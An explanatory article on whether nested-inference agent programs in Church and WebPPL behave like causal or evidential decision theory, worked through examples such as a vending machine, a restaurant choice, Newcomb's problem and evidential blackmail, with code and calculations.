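# Which decision theory nested-inference agent programs implement by default

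## How does a nested-inference program choose an action, and what would make it causal or evidential?

A probabilistic program makes random choices, so it defines a probability distribution over its possible runs instead of a single result. Languages for writing such programs also support inference. The programmer states a condition ("the grass is wet"), and the language computes the distribution of some other quantity ("did it rain?") among the runs that meet the condition. Two of these languages are Church, a relative of Lisp, and WebPPL, a later language built on JavaScript. Cognitive scientists use them to model how people reason, particularly about each other.

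That last job requires a model of an agent, meaning something that picks actions to get what it wants. A standard program for this draws a candidate action at random, simulates what follows, gives more weight to the runs that turn out well, and returns the distribution of actions in the weighted runs. Choosing an action is then an inference too. Because an inference is ordinary code, a programmer can put it inside a second inference that reasons about the agent, which is why the method is called nested inference.

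An old dispute in decision theory, the study of rational choice, bears directly on such programs. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent ranks actions by how good the world probably is, given that it takes each one. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it ranks them by how good the results they would cause are. The two theories agree in most everyday choices but differ when an action is evidence of something it does not cause.

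The agent program looks evidential because it infers an action from a good outcome, and inference uses evidence, but it also looks causal because its simulation runs forward from the action to its consequences. Determining which theory it implements therefore requires a more precise description of what the code does.

### Draws, queries and conditions

The basic random choice in Church is `flip`, a coin toss. `(flip 0.7)` returns true 70% of the time, and every call tosses the coin again, as Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum explain in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*. Comparing two fair flips therefore returns true only half the time. If the programmer first memoizes `flip`, so that it stores its first result and repeats it, the comparison always returns true. This matters for decision problems because two quantities in a program correlate only if something in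 the code connects them, such as a draw that both use or a condition that mentions both.

An inference call is a query, written `query` in Church and `Infer` in WebPPL. *Church* (Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues, 2012; first appeared in 2008) explains the meaning of a query with a simple procedure that runs the program, returns the result if it passes the test, and otherwise starts over. Practical implementations use faster methods that aim at the same distribution. Church's `query` returns a single sample from that distribution, while WebPPL's `Infer` returns the whole distribution as an object that the rest of the program can use.

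The textbook example of an agent is Sally at the vending machine, from *Inference about inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*. Sally wants a cookie. The machine has two buttons: *a* gives a bagel 90% of the time and a cookie 10% of the time, and *b* does the reverse. In WebPPL the agent looks roughly like this:

```
var machine = function(button) {
  return flip(button === 'b' ? 0.9 : 0.1) ? 'cookie' : 'bagel';
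};

var sally = function(wanted) {
  return Infer({model() {
    var button = uniformDraw(['a', 'b']);
    condition(machine(button) === wanted);
    return button;
  }});
};
```

The first line inside the query picks button *a* or *b* with probability one half each, and this distribution is the action prior. The next line passes the button to the machine as an argument, gets a food back, and applies `condition`, which discards the run if the food is not what Sally wants. Out of 100 runs, about 50 press *a* and 5 of those yield a cookie, while about 50 press *b* and 45 of those yield a cookie. That leaves 50 runs, 45 of them with *b*, so the query returns *b* with probability 0.9. If the machine were perfectly reliable, Sally would press *b* every time.

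Sally therefore chooses noisily: she is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes chooses worse ones. The chapter describes such choice as "soft-max optimal". Because the action prior favours neither button, the odds of her choosing one over the other, 9 to 1, equal the ratio of their success rates.

The query above is an agent's query. An observer's query goes around it:

```
Infer({model() {
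  var wanted = uniformDraw(['bagel', 'cookie']);
  condition(sample(sally(wanted)) === 'b');
  return wanted;
}});
```

This program infers which food Sally wanted from the fact that she pressed *b*. With the machine as described, the probability that she wanted a cookie is 0.9. The chapter then changes button *b* so that it gives either food half the time. The press is still evidence of what she wanted. A Sally who wants a cookie presses *b* with probability 0.5/(0.1 + 0.5), or 5/6, while a Sally who wants a bagel has a good alternative in *a* and presses *b* with probability only 0.5/(0.9 + 0.5), or 5/14. The inferred probability that she wanted a cookie is therefore 0.7.

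The position of a variable in the nest determines who knows its value. In another of the chapter's programs, the observer does not know how the machine works but assumes that Sally does. The code draws the machine's probabilities inside the observer's query but outside Sally's, then passes the resulting machine to Sally's query. Suppose each button's chance of giving a cookie is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Because the observer assumes that Sally chooses sensibly, seeing her press *b* when she wants a cookie raises the observer's average estimate for *b* from 0.5 to about 0.59.

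That assumption introduces a decision theory, because an observer's outer query uses the inner query to define sensible choice. The outer query therefore models Sally as following whatever theory the inner query implements.

### Two ways to write the agent

Most decision problems have utilities, numbers that grade outcomes from bad to good more finely than a goal that is either met or missed. For these, the languages offer `factor`, a softer alternative to `condition`. Each run carries a weight, and `factor(x)` adds *x* to the logarithm of that weight, which multiplies the weight by *e*ˣ. If a program draws *n* from 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability and then calls `factor(n * n)`, the three values get weights *e*⁰, *e*¹ and *e*⁴, so the value 2 has probability 54.6/58.3, or about 0.94. `condition` is the extreme case, in which a failing run gets weight zero.

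The most direct way to give an agent utilities is to swap the condition for a factor:

```
var oneLevelAgent = function() {
  return Infer({model() {
    var action = uniformDraw(actions);
    var state = world(action);
    factor(alpha * utility(state, action));
    return action;
  }});
};
```

This one-level agent draws an action and a world together and scores each simulated run by the utility that run produced. The function `world` is the agent's world model, and `alpha` sets how strongly utility counts.

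A two-level agent does its averaging first:

```
var twoLevelAgent = function() {
  return Infer({model() {
    var action = uniformDraw(actions);
    var eu = expectation(Infer({model() {
      return utility(world(action), action);
    }}));
    factor(alpha * eu);
    return action;
  }});
};
```

For each candidate action, a second query, the expectation query, simulates the world and returns a distribution of utilities. `expectation` computes the average of that distribution, and the outer query factors on the average. The two forms can rank actions differently when outcomes are uncertain, even though they look like minor variants of each other.

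The standard worked case of the two-level form comes from *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online book by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan. StampyAI, a project that collects texts on AI alignment, keeps a copy of the source of its chapter on agents as programs, dated June 21, 2018. Tom is choosing between an Italian and a French restaurant. A bad meal is worth −10 to him, a good one 6 and a spectacular one 8. The Italian place serves these with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the French place with 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. Expected utility is then

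- Italian: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.6 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2
- French: 0.05 × (−10) + 0.9 × 6 + 0.05 × 8 = 5.3

With a uniform action prior, the two-level agent chooses action *a* with probability proportional to exp(alpha × EU(*a*)), where EU(*a*) is the expected utility of *a*. At alpha = 1, the gap of 2.1 in expected utility gives Tom an 89% chance of choosing French. The chance is 50% at alpha = 0 and 99.8% at alpha = 3. As alpha grows without limit, the agent becomes a strict maximiser.

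Evans and colleagues used an agent that sometimes picks the worse restaurant because they wanted to infer people's preferences from their choices, and people make mistakes. If an observer's query models the person as a perfect maximiser, a single slip counts as proof of different preferences.

### Where the pattern came from

Choosing by inference is older than Church. In *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, Attias (2003) treated actions as hidden variables with their own priors, and planned by computing the posterior over actions given that the agent reaches its goal within a fixed number of steps. The Sally program uses the same logic.

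The Church paper applied the idea to programs. It follows a 2006 proposal by Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey, who turned a total of rewards into the probability of one final reward event, so that a planner could condition on that event. The paper's example is a game of red light, green light, in which the player wants to be past position 5 when the game ends. Moving on red is cheating and carries a 70% risk of going back to the start. Goodman and colleagues found that the program cheats most near position 0, where it has little to lose, and less as it approaches position 5. Past position 5, the probability of cheating falls sharply because moving gains nothing there. They also noted that the program's behaviour stayed fairly random even in extreme positions. The program is a one-level agent that draws actions from a fair coin, simulates the game and conditions each run on that run's own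 reward. Goodman and colleagues remark near the end of the paper that a query inside a query could represent one agent reasoning about another.

Two-level agents came only after the languages improved. In *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Inference in Recursive Probabilistic Programs*, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2012) stated the rule that the restaurant agent would later follow, in which choice probabilities are proportional to exp(α · E[U(a; s)]), with the expectation taken over a belief distribution P(s). They observed that this rule fits awkwardly into a language whose queries return samples. One sample gives only one utility, but the rule uses an average, so the program must be able to hold an entire distribution as a value. Their algorithm makes this easy because it does exact inference.

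The method detects identical parts of a computation and solves them only once. In a model of speakers and listeners who reason about each other, its running time grew in proportion to the depth of the reasoning, while the time for existing sampling methods grew exponentially. The method also handled a noisy version of the blue-eyed islanders puzzle, in which each islander must work out their own eye colour from what everyone else does or fails to do each day. With four islanders, all blue-eyed, the program assigns a high probability to the textbook answer, that they all leave on the fourth day.

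The belief distribution in Stuhlmüller and Goodman's formula is P(s), which does not include the action. This implies that the agent's beliefs about the state stay the same whichever action it considers, an assumption on which EDT and CDT disagree.

Two years later, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2014) set out the programme more fully in *Reasoning about reasoning by nested conditioning*, which uses nested queries as the basis for a theory of how people understand other minds. In slides on the paper, Chen and Chang (2019) explain that modellers had previously applied conditioning to a model from outside, and that nested queries made it part of the model, so knowledge about how an agent reasons takes the same form as any other knowledge. The paper's other examples include two agents trying to coordinate and players of tic-tac-toe.

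Evans and colleagues then used the pattern in a teaching book, first published in 2016. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, where Evans worked, announced it as a guide to richer models of human planning, including biases. Other teachers reused the code. *Analyzing Bayesian cognitive models*, from a WebPPL course, opens with the same two restaurants and the same probabilities.

The book's chapter on agents as programs introduces planning as inference with a simpler version of Tom, who only wants pizza. The program samples a restaurant and conditions on the outcome being pizza. The chapter explains that one imagines observing the outcome one prefers and infers the action that caused it. In the 2018 source file, that sentence is followed by an editorial comment that isn't visible on the web page: "address evidential vs causal decision theory?"

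The comment is well placed, because the sentence before it mixes evidential language, about observing and inferring, with causal language, about an action causing a consequence. The rest of the chapter in the 2018 version discusses expected utility and does not address the question. Later versions may differ, since GitPedia's *Agentmodels.org* dates the repository's latest update to June 18, 2026. The examples run on a 2019 build of WebPPL, which the maintainers deliberately froze because the language is no longer actively developed.

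### Evidential and causal expected utility

The traditional way to evaluate an action is to list the possible states of the world, give each a probability, and average the action's utility over the states. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, points out that this works only if the states are independent of the actions. For example, locking a bicycle lowers the probability that it will be stolen, so someone deciding whether to lock it should not use the same probability of theft for both actions. If they did, leaving it unlocked would always look better, because locking it takes effort whether or not it is stolen.

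EDT repairs the recipe by making the probabilities conditional on the action. Write *s* for a state, *a* for an action and U(*s*, *a*) for the utility of the two together. The evidential value of an action is

EDT(*a*) = Σₛ P(*s* | *a*) · U(*s*, *a*)

and the agent should choose the action with the highest value. Locking the bicycle now wins, because theft is less probable given a lock.

CDT has the same sum with a different probability in it:

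CDT(*a*) = Σₛ P(*s* | do(*a*)) · U(*s*, *a*)

The expression do(*a*) stands for an intervention that sets the action to *a* and cuts the action's dependence on its own causes. For example, a low barometer needle is evidence of a storm, so P(storm | needle low) is high. But pushing the needle down has no effect on the weather, so P(storm | do(needle low)) is the ordinary chance of a storm.

Suppose a program generates an action along with everything else in the world. To estimate P(*s* | *a*), we run the program unchanged many times and measure how often *s* occurs among the runs that produce *a*. To estimate P(*s* | do(*a*)), we first replace the line that produces the action with the constant *a*, leave every other line alone, and measure how often *s* occurs across all runs. The two probabilities differ only if the action gives evidence about the state beyond its effect on the state.

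An agent's query resembles both procedures. It draws the action at random and then weights or filters runs, which is conditioning. It also passes the action to the world model as a fixed argument, which is much like replacing a line with a constant.

Much of AI treats the agent as separate from its environment and its actions as inputs from outside, so the difference between causal and evidential decision theory never shows up. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that once the agent is part of the world it reasons about, expected utility no longer has one obvious definition, and the literature splits between the two theories.

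### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the best-known case in which causal and evidential decision theory disagree. An agent faces a clear box containing 1 unit of utility and an opaque box containing either 10 units or nothing. It may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice, and it put 10 units in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. By the time the agent chooses, nothing it does can change what the boxes contain.

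| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | 10 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 11 | 1 |

The state *s* here is the forecast. For EDT, the action is strong evidence about it:

- EDT(one-box) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9
- EDT(two-box) = 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2

So EDT recommends one-boxing by a wide margin, though the margin depends on the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor is right with probability *r*, the expected value is 10*r* for one-boxing and 10(1 − *r*) + 1 for two-boxing. One-boxing is therefore better whenever *r* is above 0.55, which is only slightly better than chance.

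For CDT, an intervention on the choice leaves the forecast where it was, so the forecast has the same probability under both actions. At even odds:

- CDT(one-box) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5
- CDT(two-box) = 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 1 = 6

Two-boxing is worth exactly 1 more than one-boxing at any odds, not just even ones. If the forecast was one-boxing with probability *p*, one-boxing is worth 10*p* and two-boxing is worth 10*p* + 1.

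Philosophers have argued for decades about which answer is right. One-boxers point out that people who take one box tend to get 10, while people who take both tend to get 1. Two-boxers reply that the predictor has already rewarded or punished people for the choice it expected them to make, so anyone choosing now gets 1 more by taking both. The two theories rank the actions in opposite orders, so a program's output can show which ranking it uses.

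A two-level agent with a uniform action prior and alpha = 1 one-boxes with probability 0.999 if its expectation query returns the evidential values, which are 9 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing. If the query returns the causal values, 5 and 6, that probability falls to 0.27.

### What counts as implementing a theory

EDT and CDT each specify a best action, while a softmax agent returns a distribution that gives every action some probability. It therefore makes sense to compare how they rank the actions. Here, a program implements a decision theory if it ranks the actions in the same order as the theory does across a class of problems.

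The program's output probabilities alone don't show how it ranks actions, because they also depend on the action prior. Suppose the prior favours one-boxing by 99 to 1, and the agent has the causal values at alpha = 1. The output odds for one-boxing are 99 × *e*⁻¹, about 36 to 1, so the agent takes one box 97% of the time. The weighting has lowered the probability of one-boxing from 99%, as a causal theorist would want, but the prior is so lopsided that the agent still looks like an evidentialist. A program's rating of an action should therefore be measured by the action's output probability divided by its prior probability. Dividing by a uniform prior doesn't change the ranking, which is one reason to use a uniform prior in tests.

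The definition uses a class of problems because a program's choice in a single problem can be misleading. In Sally's vending machine problem, both theories rank *b* above *a*, since the only link between Sally's choice and the food is the press itself, so her choice can't show which theory the program follows. The theories disagree in Newcomb's problem, but a program that always favours the first action on its list will one-box if one-boxing happens to be listed first, and nobody would call that program evidential.

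Whether a nested-inference program is causal or evidential also depends on its world model, and Newcomb's problem can be modelled in several ways. One programmer may write the forecast as a separate coin toss inside `world`. Another may write it as a copy of the action that comes out wrong 10% of the time. A third may draw the agent's character first and generate both the forecast and the action from that. All three could call their model "Newcomb's problem", yet the same agent's query could give different answers in each. A claim that the pattern implements EDT or CDT therefore has to specify how the code connects the forecast to the action, as well as which form of agent it uses.

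## Which theory does the program follow when the action is an independent random draw?

The program follows both theories, because they agree in this case. The restaurant agent draws its candidate action with `uniformDraw`, and nothing else in the model influences the draw, so learning which restaurant it drew gives us no evidence about the world beyond what eating there would cause. EDT therefore assigns each action the same value as CDT does, and we can't tell from the program's choices which theory it implements.

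The result holds only if the action comes from a source with no causes in the model and the program does not condition on anything that depends on both the action and the state of the world.

### The proof in code

Tom's choice between restaurants is almost too simple to test this. In StampyAI's copy of the chapter, the function `transition` takes a state and an action but never uses the state. The code passes in the label `'initialState'`, and the version in *Analyzing Bayesian cognitive models* passes `null`. The model therefore has only one background state, so no action can be evidence about which state holds. Everitt and colleagues prove a general form of this point for agents that act repeatedly, showing that if one hidden state has probability 1, CDT is equivalent to the version of EDT that treats only the next action as evidence.

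We can give Tom something to be uncertain about without changing the published numbers. Suppose the town's kitchens are quiet on half the nights and busy on the rest, and both restaurants cook better on quiet nights. Each cell below gives the probabilities of a bad meal (worth −10), a good meal (6) and a spectacular meal (8), followed by the expected utility.

| | Quiet night | Busy night | Average over nights |
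|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 (5.0) | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 (1.4) | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 (3.2) |
| French | 0, 0.9, 0.1 (6.2) | 0.1, 0.9, 0 (4.4) | 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 (5.3) |

The last column matches the original example. Here are two ways to compute the expected utility of a candidate restaurant, one for each theory:

```
var evidentialEU = function(candidate) {
  return expectation(Infer({model() {
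    var night = flip(0.5) ? 'quiet' : 'busy';
    var action = uniformDraw(['italian', 'french']);
    condition(action === candidate);
    return utility(transition(night, action));
  }}));
};

var causalEU = function(candidate) {
  return expectation(Infer({model() {
    var night = flip(0.5) ? 'quiet' : 'busy';
    return utility(transition(night, candidate));
  }}));
};
```

The published agent has the causal form because it passes the candidate action to `transition` as an argument and never conditions on it. The evidential version draws a restaurant as part of the simulated world and keeps only the runs where the draw matches the candidate.

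Both queries start with `flip`, which settles the night. That line doesn't mention the restaurant, so each kind of night has probability one half.

In the evidential version, `uniformDraw` then picks a restaurant from the same list on quiet and busy nights. Each restaurant is therefore equally likely on either kind of night, and each of the four combinations of night and restaurant has probability one quarter.

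Next, `condition` discards every run in which the draw differs from the candidate. If the candidate is the Italian restaurant, two combinations remain: Italian on a quiet night and Italian on a busy one. Each has weight one quarter, which `Infer` rescales to one half. Sampling gives the same result, since Probabilistic Models of Cognition's *Prologue* on inference algorithms treats enumerating runs and rejecting samples as equivalent definitions of `condition`. Out of 1,000 simulated evenings, conditioning discards about 250 quiet ones and 250 busy ones. Half of the remaining evenings are busy, as before conditioning.

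In every surviving run, `action` equals `candidate`, so `transition` is called with the same arguments as in `causalEU`, and the nights have the same probabilities. Both functions return 3.2 for Italian and 5.3 for French. The two-level agent therefore chooses French with 89% probability at alpha = 1, whichever function supplies the expected utility.

### The general argument

Write *s* for the background state, meaning everything the action doesn't affect, and *o* for the outcome, which may depend on both. The restaurant program has the night as *s* and the meal as *o*. Because the program draws the action separately from the state, a complete run has probability

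P(*s*, *a*, *o*) = P(*s*) · P(*a*) · P(*o* | *s*, *a*)

Conditioning on the action divides by P(*a*), which cancels:

P(*s* | *a*) = P(*s*) · P(*a*) / P(*a*) = P(*s*)

Intervening deletes the line that draws the action, and with it the factor P(*a*). The line that draws the state stays as it was, so P(*s* | do(*a*)) = P(*s*) too. It follows that the outcome has the same distribution either way:

P(*o* | *a*) = Σₛ P(*s*) · P(*o* | *s*, *a*) = P(*o* | do(*a*))

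EDT and CDT therefore give each action the same expected utility.

Since P(*a*) cancels, the evidential values don't depend on the action prior. A program that drew Italian 99% of the time would still value it at 3.2. The argument also shows that the whole distribution of outcomes is the same under both theories, so any score computed from that distribution is the same too. This applies to the one-level agent, even though that agent can rank the two restaurants in the opposite order.

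The formula for interventions in Pearl's *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013; first published in 1994) shows why conditioning and intervening agree here. To condition on an action, we divide the probability of each complete run containing it by P(*a*), whereas to intervene, we divide by the probability of the action given its causes. `uniformDraw` has no causes in the model, so for Tom both divisors are one half.

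Pearl also gives a condition for observing an action and setting it to have the same effect on another variable. Once we know the action, its causes must give no further information about that variable. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) restates this rule in terms of back-door paths, which are paths between the action and the outcome that start with an arrow into the action. An action with no causes has no back-door paths because no arrows point into it.

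An observer who watches Tom can't tell whether he follows EDT or CDT either. *Analyzing Bayesian cognitive models* infers alpha from a list of example choices, three Italian and the rest French. The probability of those choices depends only on alpha and the gap in expected utility, which is 2.1 under both theories. More data of the same kind would therefore only make the estimate of alpha more precise.

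### How the result can fail

The proof fails when a cause of the action also affects the outcome. Suppose Tom goes to the French restaurant on 90% of busy nights and 10% of quiet ones. His choice is then evidence about the kitchens. The evidential values become 4.64 for Italian and 4.58 for French, while the causal values remain 3.2 and 5.3.

A condition can also invalidate the proof, even if the action is still a fair coin toss. Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) describes a problem, Evidential Blackmail, that shows how. An artificial agent trades on the stock market and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the agent perfectly. The researcher asks the agent for $100 million only if either there is a scandal or the agent will pay, but not both. The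 agent knows all this and has just received the request.

If we write the perfect prediction as a reading of the action itself, the core of the problem is three lines:

```
var scandal = flip(0.004);
var pay = flip(0.5);
condition(scandal !== pay);
```

The two draws are independent, but the condition depends on both. Among the runs that meet the condition, a scandal occurs exactly when the agent refuses to pay. EDT therefore values paying at −$100 million and refusing at −$150 million, so it recommends paying. Soares and Fallenstein call this reasoning flawed because payment has no effect on whether the scandal happened.

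The causal calculation starts from the probability of a scandal given that the request arrived. If `pay` is a fair coin toss, the filter removes half of the runs with a scandal and half of those without, so the probability is still 0.4%. Paying is then worth −100.6 and refusing −0.6.

The order of the steps matters. If we replace `pay` with a constant and then apply the condition, we get the evidential numbers back, because when `pay` is true, the condition keeps only the runs without a scandal. To get the causal numbers, we have to apply the condition first, keep the resulting probability of a scandal, and only then set the action. So when a program contains a condition like this one, we need to know both whether the action is an argument and whether the condition runs before or after the program fixes that argument.

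Conditions that concern only the state don't make the two theories disagree. The Monty Hall problem, an exercise in the chapter on agents as programs, is a good test because it has a hidden state. Alice has picked one of three doors, the host has opened another to reveal a goat, and Alice must decide whether to switch. The exercise draws her decision with `uniformDraw`. The host's door is evidence about where the prize is, but the host opens it before Alice decides, so it doesn't depend on whether she switches. Switching wins two times out of three. If the prize is worth 10, the expected utility under both theories is 6.67 for switching and 3.33 for staying, and an agent with alpha at 1 switches about 97% of the time.

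The result can fail less visibly if the world model contains the agent's own decision procedure. Soares and Fallenstein's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the world model computes the opponent's move by running the same code as the agent.

Argument passing changes the agent's own move but not the opponent's. If the opponent cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so the agent should defect. If the model instead contains the whole agent and treats the output of the agent's code as uncertain, then conditioning on the agent's move makes the opponent's move always match it. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, so the agent should cooperate.

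The two agents' moves match because the same deterministic code gives the same answer twice, even though no arrow runs from one move to the other and the agents share no coin toss. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their causal graphs leave out this logical link. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, a post on the Alignment Forum, draws the same distinction in general terms, saying that plugging an action into a model of the environment tends to give a different result from plugging in the agent and conditioning on its action.

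Sampling twice from a softmax agent's query in WebPPL gives two independent draws from the same distribution, so having a copy of the agent doesn't by itself make their moves correlate. The moves correlate if the programmer memoizes the sampled move, or if the model is uncertain about a feature that both copies share, such as alpha.

### Actions with zero probability

The random draw also ensures that the conditional expected utilities EDT uses are defined. An action's expected utility conditional on taking it is undefined if the action has probability zero, but `uniformDraw` gives every action on its list a positive probability.

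Soares and Fallenstein regard conditioning on probability-zero actions as a serious difficulty for EDT. They imagine a deterministic agent in a deterministic world, with an accurate description of both. The description assigns probability zero to every action except the one the agent will take, so EDT has nothing to compare that action with. Christiano (2018), in *EDT vs CDT 2*, defends EDT but counts this problem as an important argument for CDT.

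When a condition has probability zero, one standard approach lets the missing conditional take an arbitrary value, as Jacobs, Széles and Stein (2025) explain in *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality*. Their own approach treats updating as an operation that sometimes has no result. A program that reruns itself until the condition holds will run forever if the condition is impossible. The rules for exchanging observations and interventions also depend on positive probabilities, as *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) points out in a footnote.

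An arbitrary value can lead an agent to choose the worse action. In the "5 and 10" problem, an agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and its world model assigns probability 1 to taking the five. In *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, Jessica Taylor explains that the estimated value of taking the ten is then arbitrary. If that estimate is low enough, the agent takes the five, which makes the world model correct.

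Taylor noticed that this trap is extremely unstable. If the agent has any positive probability *ε* of taking the ten-dollar bill, the bill's conditional value is 10*ε*/*ε*, which is exactly 10. Taylor's proposed decision theory therefore defines the problematic conditionals as limits of cases in which every action has some probability, and Taylor proves that the resulting agent takes the ten. The method isn't a complete fix, because a comment on the post describes a problem split between two agents where the second can choose an expected utility of 0.5 when 1 is available. This happens because, in the cases used to take the limit, the first agent is more likely to pick an outcome worth 0 if the second would choose well.

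The restaurant program doesn't need limits, because each action's probability in its model stays at one half even if the agent almost never picks that action. At alpha = 10, Tom chooses the Italian restaurant about once in 1.3 billion decisions, but the program still draws it as a candidate half the time. Argument passing is even more robust, because `causalEU` never conditions on the action and would return a value even for an action of probability zero. However, if a programmer gave an action zero prior probability, the agent still couldn't choose it, because the agent's query would never propose it.

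The program's model of the draw is therefore wrong about what Tom does. In the model, Tom chooses at even odds, but the query returns French 89% of the time. Everitt and colleagues accept a similar mismatch when they require the agent's model to give every action positive probability, even though the agent's actual policy is deterministic.

This mismatch would matter in some problems. Abram Demski argues in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 1)* that the two theories coincide under four assumptions. Both theories use the same network of variables, every action has some minimum probability, the agent knows the probabilities with which it will act, and nothing influences the action except the choice of those probabilities. The restaurant program does not meet the third assumption. Demski needs that assumption because other parts of the world might respond to the agent's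 probabilities, and the action could then reveal those probabilities. Nothing in Tom's world responds to them, so the mismatch is harmless.

Soares and Fallenstein consider adding uncertainty about the agent's action and find this unsatisfactory. In their example, an agent almost always takes a worse action and takes the best one only if cosmic rays have hit it. Every action then has positive probability, but taking the best one is evidence that the agent is damaged.

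Suppose the agent takes the ten-dollar bill only after a cosmic ray hit, that a hit has a one in a million chance, and that the damage costs $8. EDT values the ten at 10 − 8 = 2 and the five at 5, so it picks the five. Taylor's calculation with *ε* gave the right answer because nothing else in the 5 and 10 problem was correlated with the action. If we replace the line that makes the action depend on the cosmic ray with `uniformDraw`, a hit is equally unlikely whichever bill the agent takes, and the ten is worth almost exactly 10 under both EDT and CDT. The evidential value is defined whenever the action has positive probability, but it equals the causal value here because the draw is independent of the hit.

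## Does it matter whether the program scores sampled utility or expected utility?

Scoring sampled utility instead of expected utility reverses Tom's usual choice. At alpha = 1, the two-level agent, which scores expected utility, goes to the French restaurant 89% of the time. If the programmer removes the expectation query and factors on the utility of each simulated meal, the resulting one-level agent goes to the Italian restaurant 62% of the time. The action is still an independent random draw, so EDT and CDT agree. Both rank French first, so the one-level agent follows neither theory.

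### The two choice rules

A factor multiplies the probability of a run by exp(alpha × U), where U is the number the program scores. In the one-level agent, a run contains an action *a* and an outcome *o*, so its weight is P(*a*) · P(*o* | *a*) · exp(alpha · U(*o*)). The query returns only the action, so we add up the weights of all runs that share an action:

one-level weight of *a* = P(*a*) · Σₒ P(*o* | *a*) · exp(alpha · U(*o*)) = P(*a*) · E[exp(alpha · U) | *a*]

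In the two-level agent, the expectation query has already reduced the possible outcomes to one number before the factor applies. A run of the agent's query therefore contains only an action:

two-level weight of *a* = P(*a*) · exp(alpha · E[U | *a*])

In both cases, dividing each action's weight by the total weight of all actions gives its choice probability. The only difference is whether the program averages before or after it exponentiates.

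For the restaurants at alpha = 1, a good meal multiplies a run's weight by *e*⁶, about 403, and a spectacular one by *e*⁸, about 2,981. A bad meal multiplies it by *e*⁻¹⁰, which is almost zero. The averages are

- Italian: 0.2 × 0.00005 + 0.6 × 403 + 0.2 × 2,981 ≈ 838
- French: 0.05 × 0.00005 + 0.9 × 403 + 0.05 × 2,981 ≈ 512

With equal priors, Tom picks Italian with probability 838/1,350, or 62%. The bad meals contribute almost nothing to either sum, so the one-level agent would choose the same way if a bad meal were worth −1,000 instead of −10. The two-level agent would then almost never choose Italian.

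### Why the one-level agent favours gambles

The exponential function grows faster and faster, so a gamble gets more weight than a guaranteed outcome with the same expected utility. A coin toss between 10 and 0 has an expected utility of 5, but at alpha = 1 the one-level agent gives it the same weight as a guaranteed 9.3. On the same scale, the Italian restaurant is worth 6.7 and the French one 6.2, although their expected utilities are 3.2 and 5.3.

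Raising alpha makes the two-level agent a strict maximiser of expected utility, but it makes the one-level agent consider only the best possible outcome. Both restaurants can serve a spectacular meal, with probability 0.2 at the Italian restaurant and 0.05 at the other, so Tom's chance of choosing Italian approaches 0.2/0.25, or 80%. Conditioning on a spectacular meal gives the same 80%. StampyAI's copy of the chapter on agents as programs says that, with the move from `condition` to `factor`, Tom wants the action with better outcomes on average rather than the one most likely to produce the best outcome. The chapter's code achieves this by putting an expectation inside the factor; with `factor` alone, Tom would still have favoured Italian.

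Lowering alpha below about 0.35 fixes the order, so the one-level agent ranks French first, but it then chooses almost at random. At alpha = 0.1, it picks French 52% of the time.

The ranking therefore also depends on the units of utility. If we divided all of Tom's utilities by ten and left alpha at 1, Tom would switch from favouring Italian to slightly favouring French. This can't happen under EDT or CDT, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number never changes which option has the highest expected utility.

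The one-level agent ranks actions by expected utility if exp(alpha · U) is taken as the utility function. For an independent draw, this makes the agent both evidential and causal with respect to the transformed utilities. But the programmer wrote U, and the program does not rank actions by the expected value of U under either theory.

The transformation is harmless when utility has only two possible values. If Sally either gets her cookie or doesn't, both formulas rank the buttons by the probability of a cookie. The problem therefore doesn't appear in the vending machine examples, and a programmer who began with `condition` and a yes-or-no goal could easily reuse the one-level pattern for graded utilities without noticing.

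A one-level program can also rank graded outcomes correctly if it doesn't exponentiate utility. Suppose we add 10 to Tom's utilities, making them 0, 16 and 18, and keep each run with probability U/18. An action's weight is then proportional to its prior times E[U | *a*]. Tom picks French with odds of 15.3 to 13.2, or 54% of the time, which is a weak preference in the right direction.

### What happens to beliefs about the world

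The factor changes more than the action. It applies to whole runs, so it raises the probability of anything in the run that goes along with high utility, including things Tom can't influence. To see this, we can bring back the quiet and busy nights, make the agent one-level and ask it for the night instead of the restaurant:

```
Infer({model() {
  var night = flip(0.5) ? 'quiet' : 'busy';
  var action = uniformDraw(['italian', 'french']);
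  factor(utility(transition(night, action)));
  return night;
}});
```

Half of all nights are quiet, but this query returns "quiet" with probability 0.67 because both kitchens cook better on quiet nights, which gives quiet runs more weight. The query also chooses a restaurant as if Tom could count on good luck once there. Among the weighted runs in which he eats Italian, 71% of the meals are spectacular and about one in 92 million is bad, whereas in the world model 20% are spectacular and 20% are bad.

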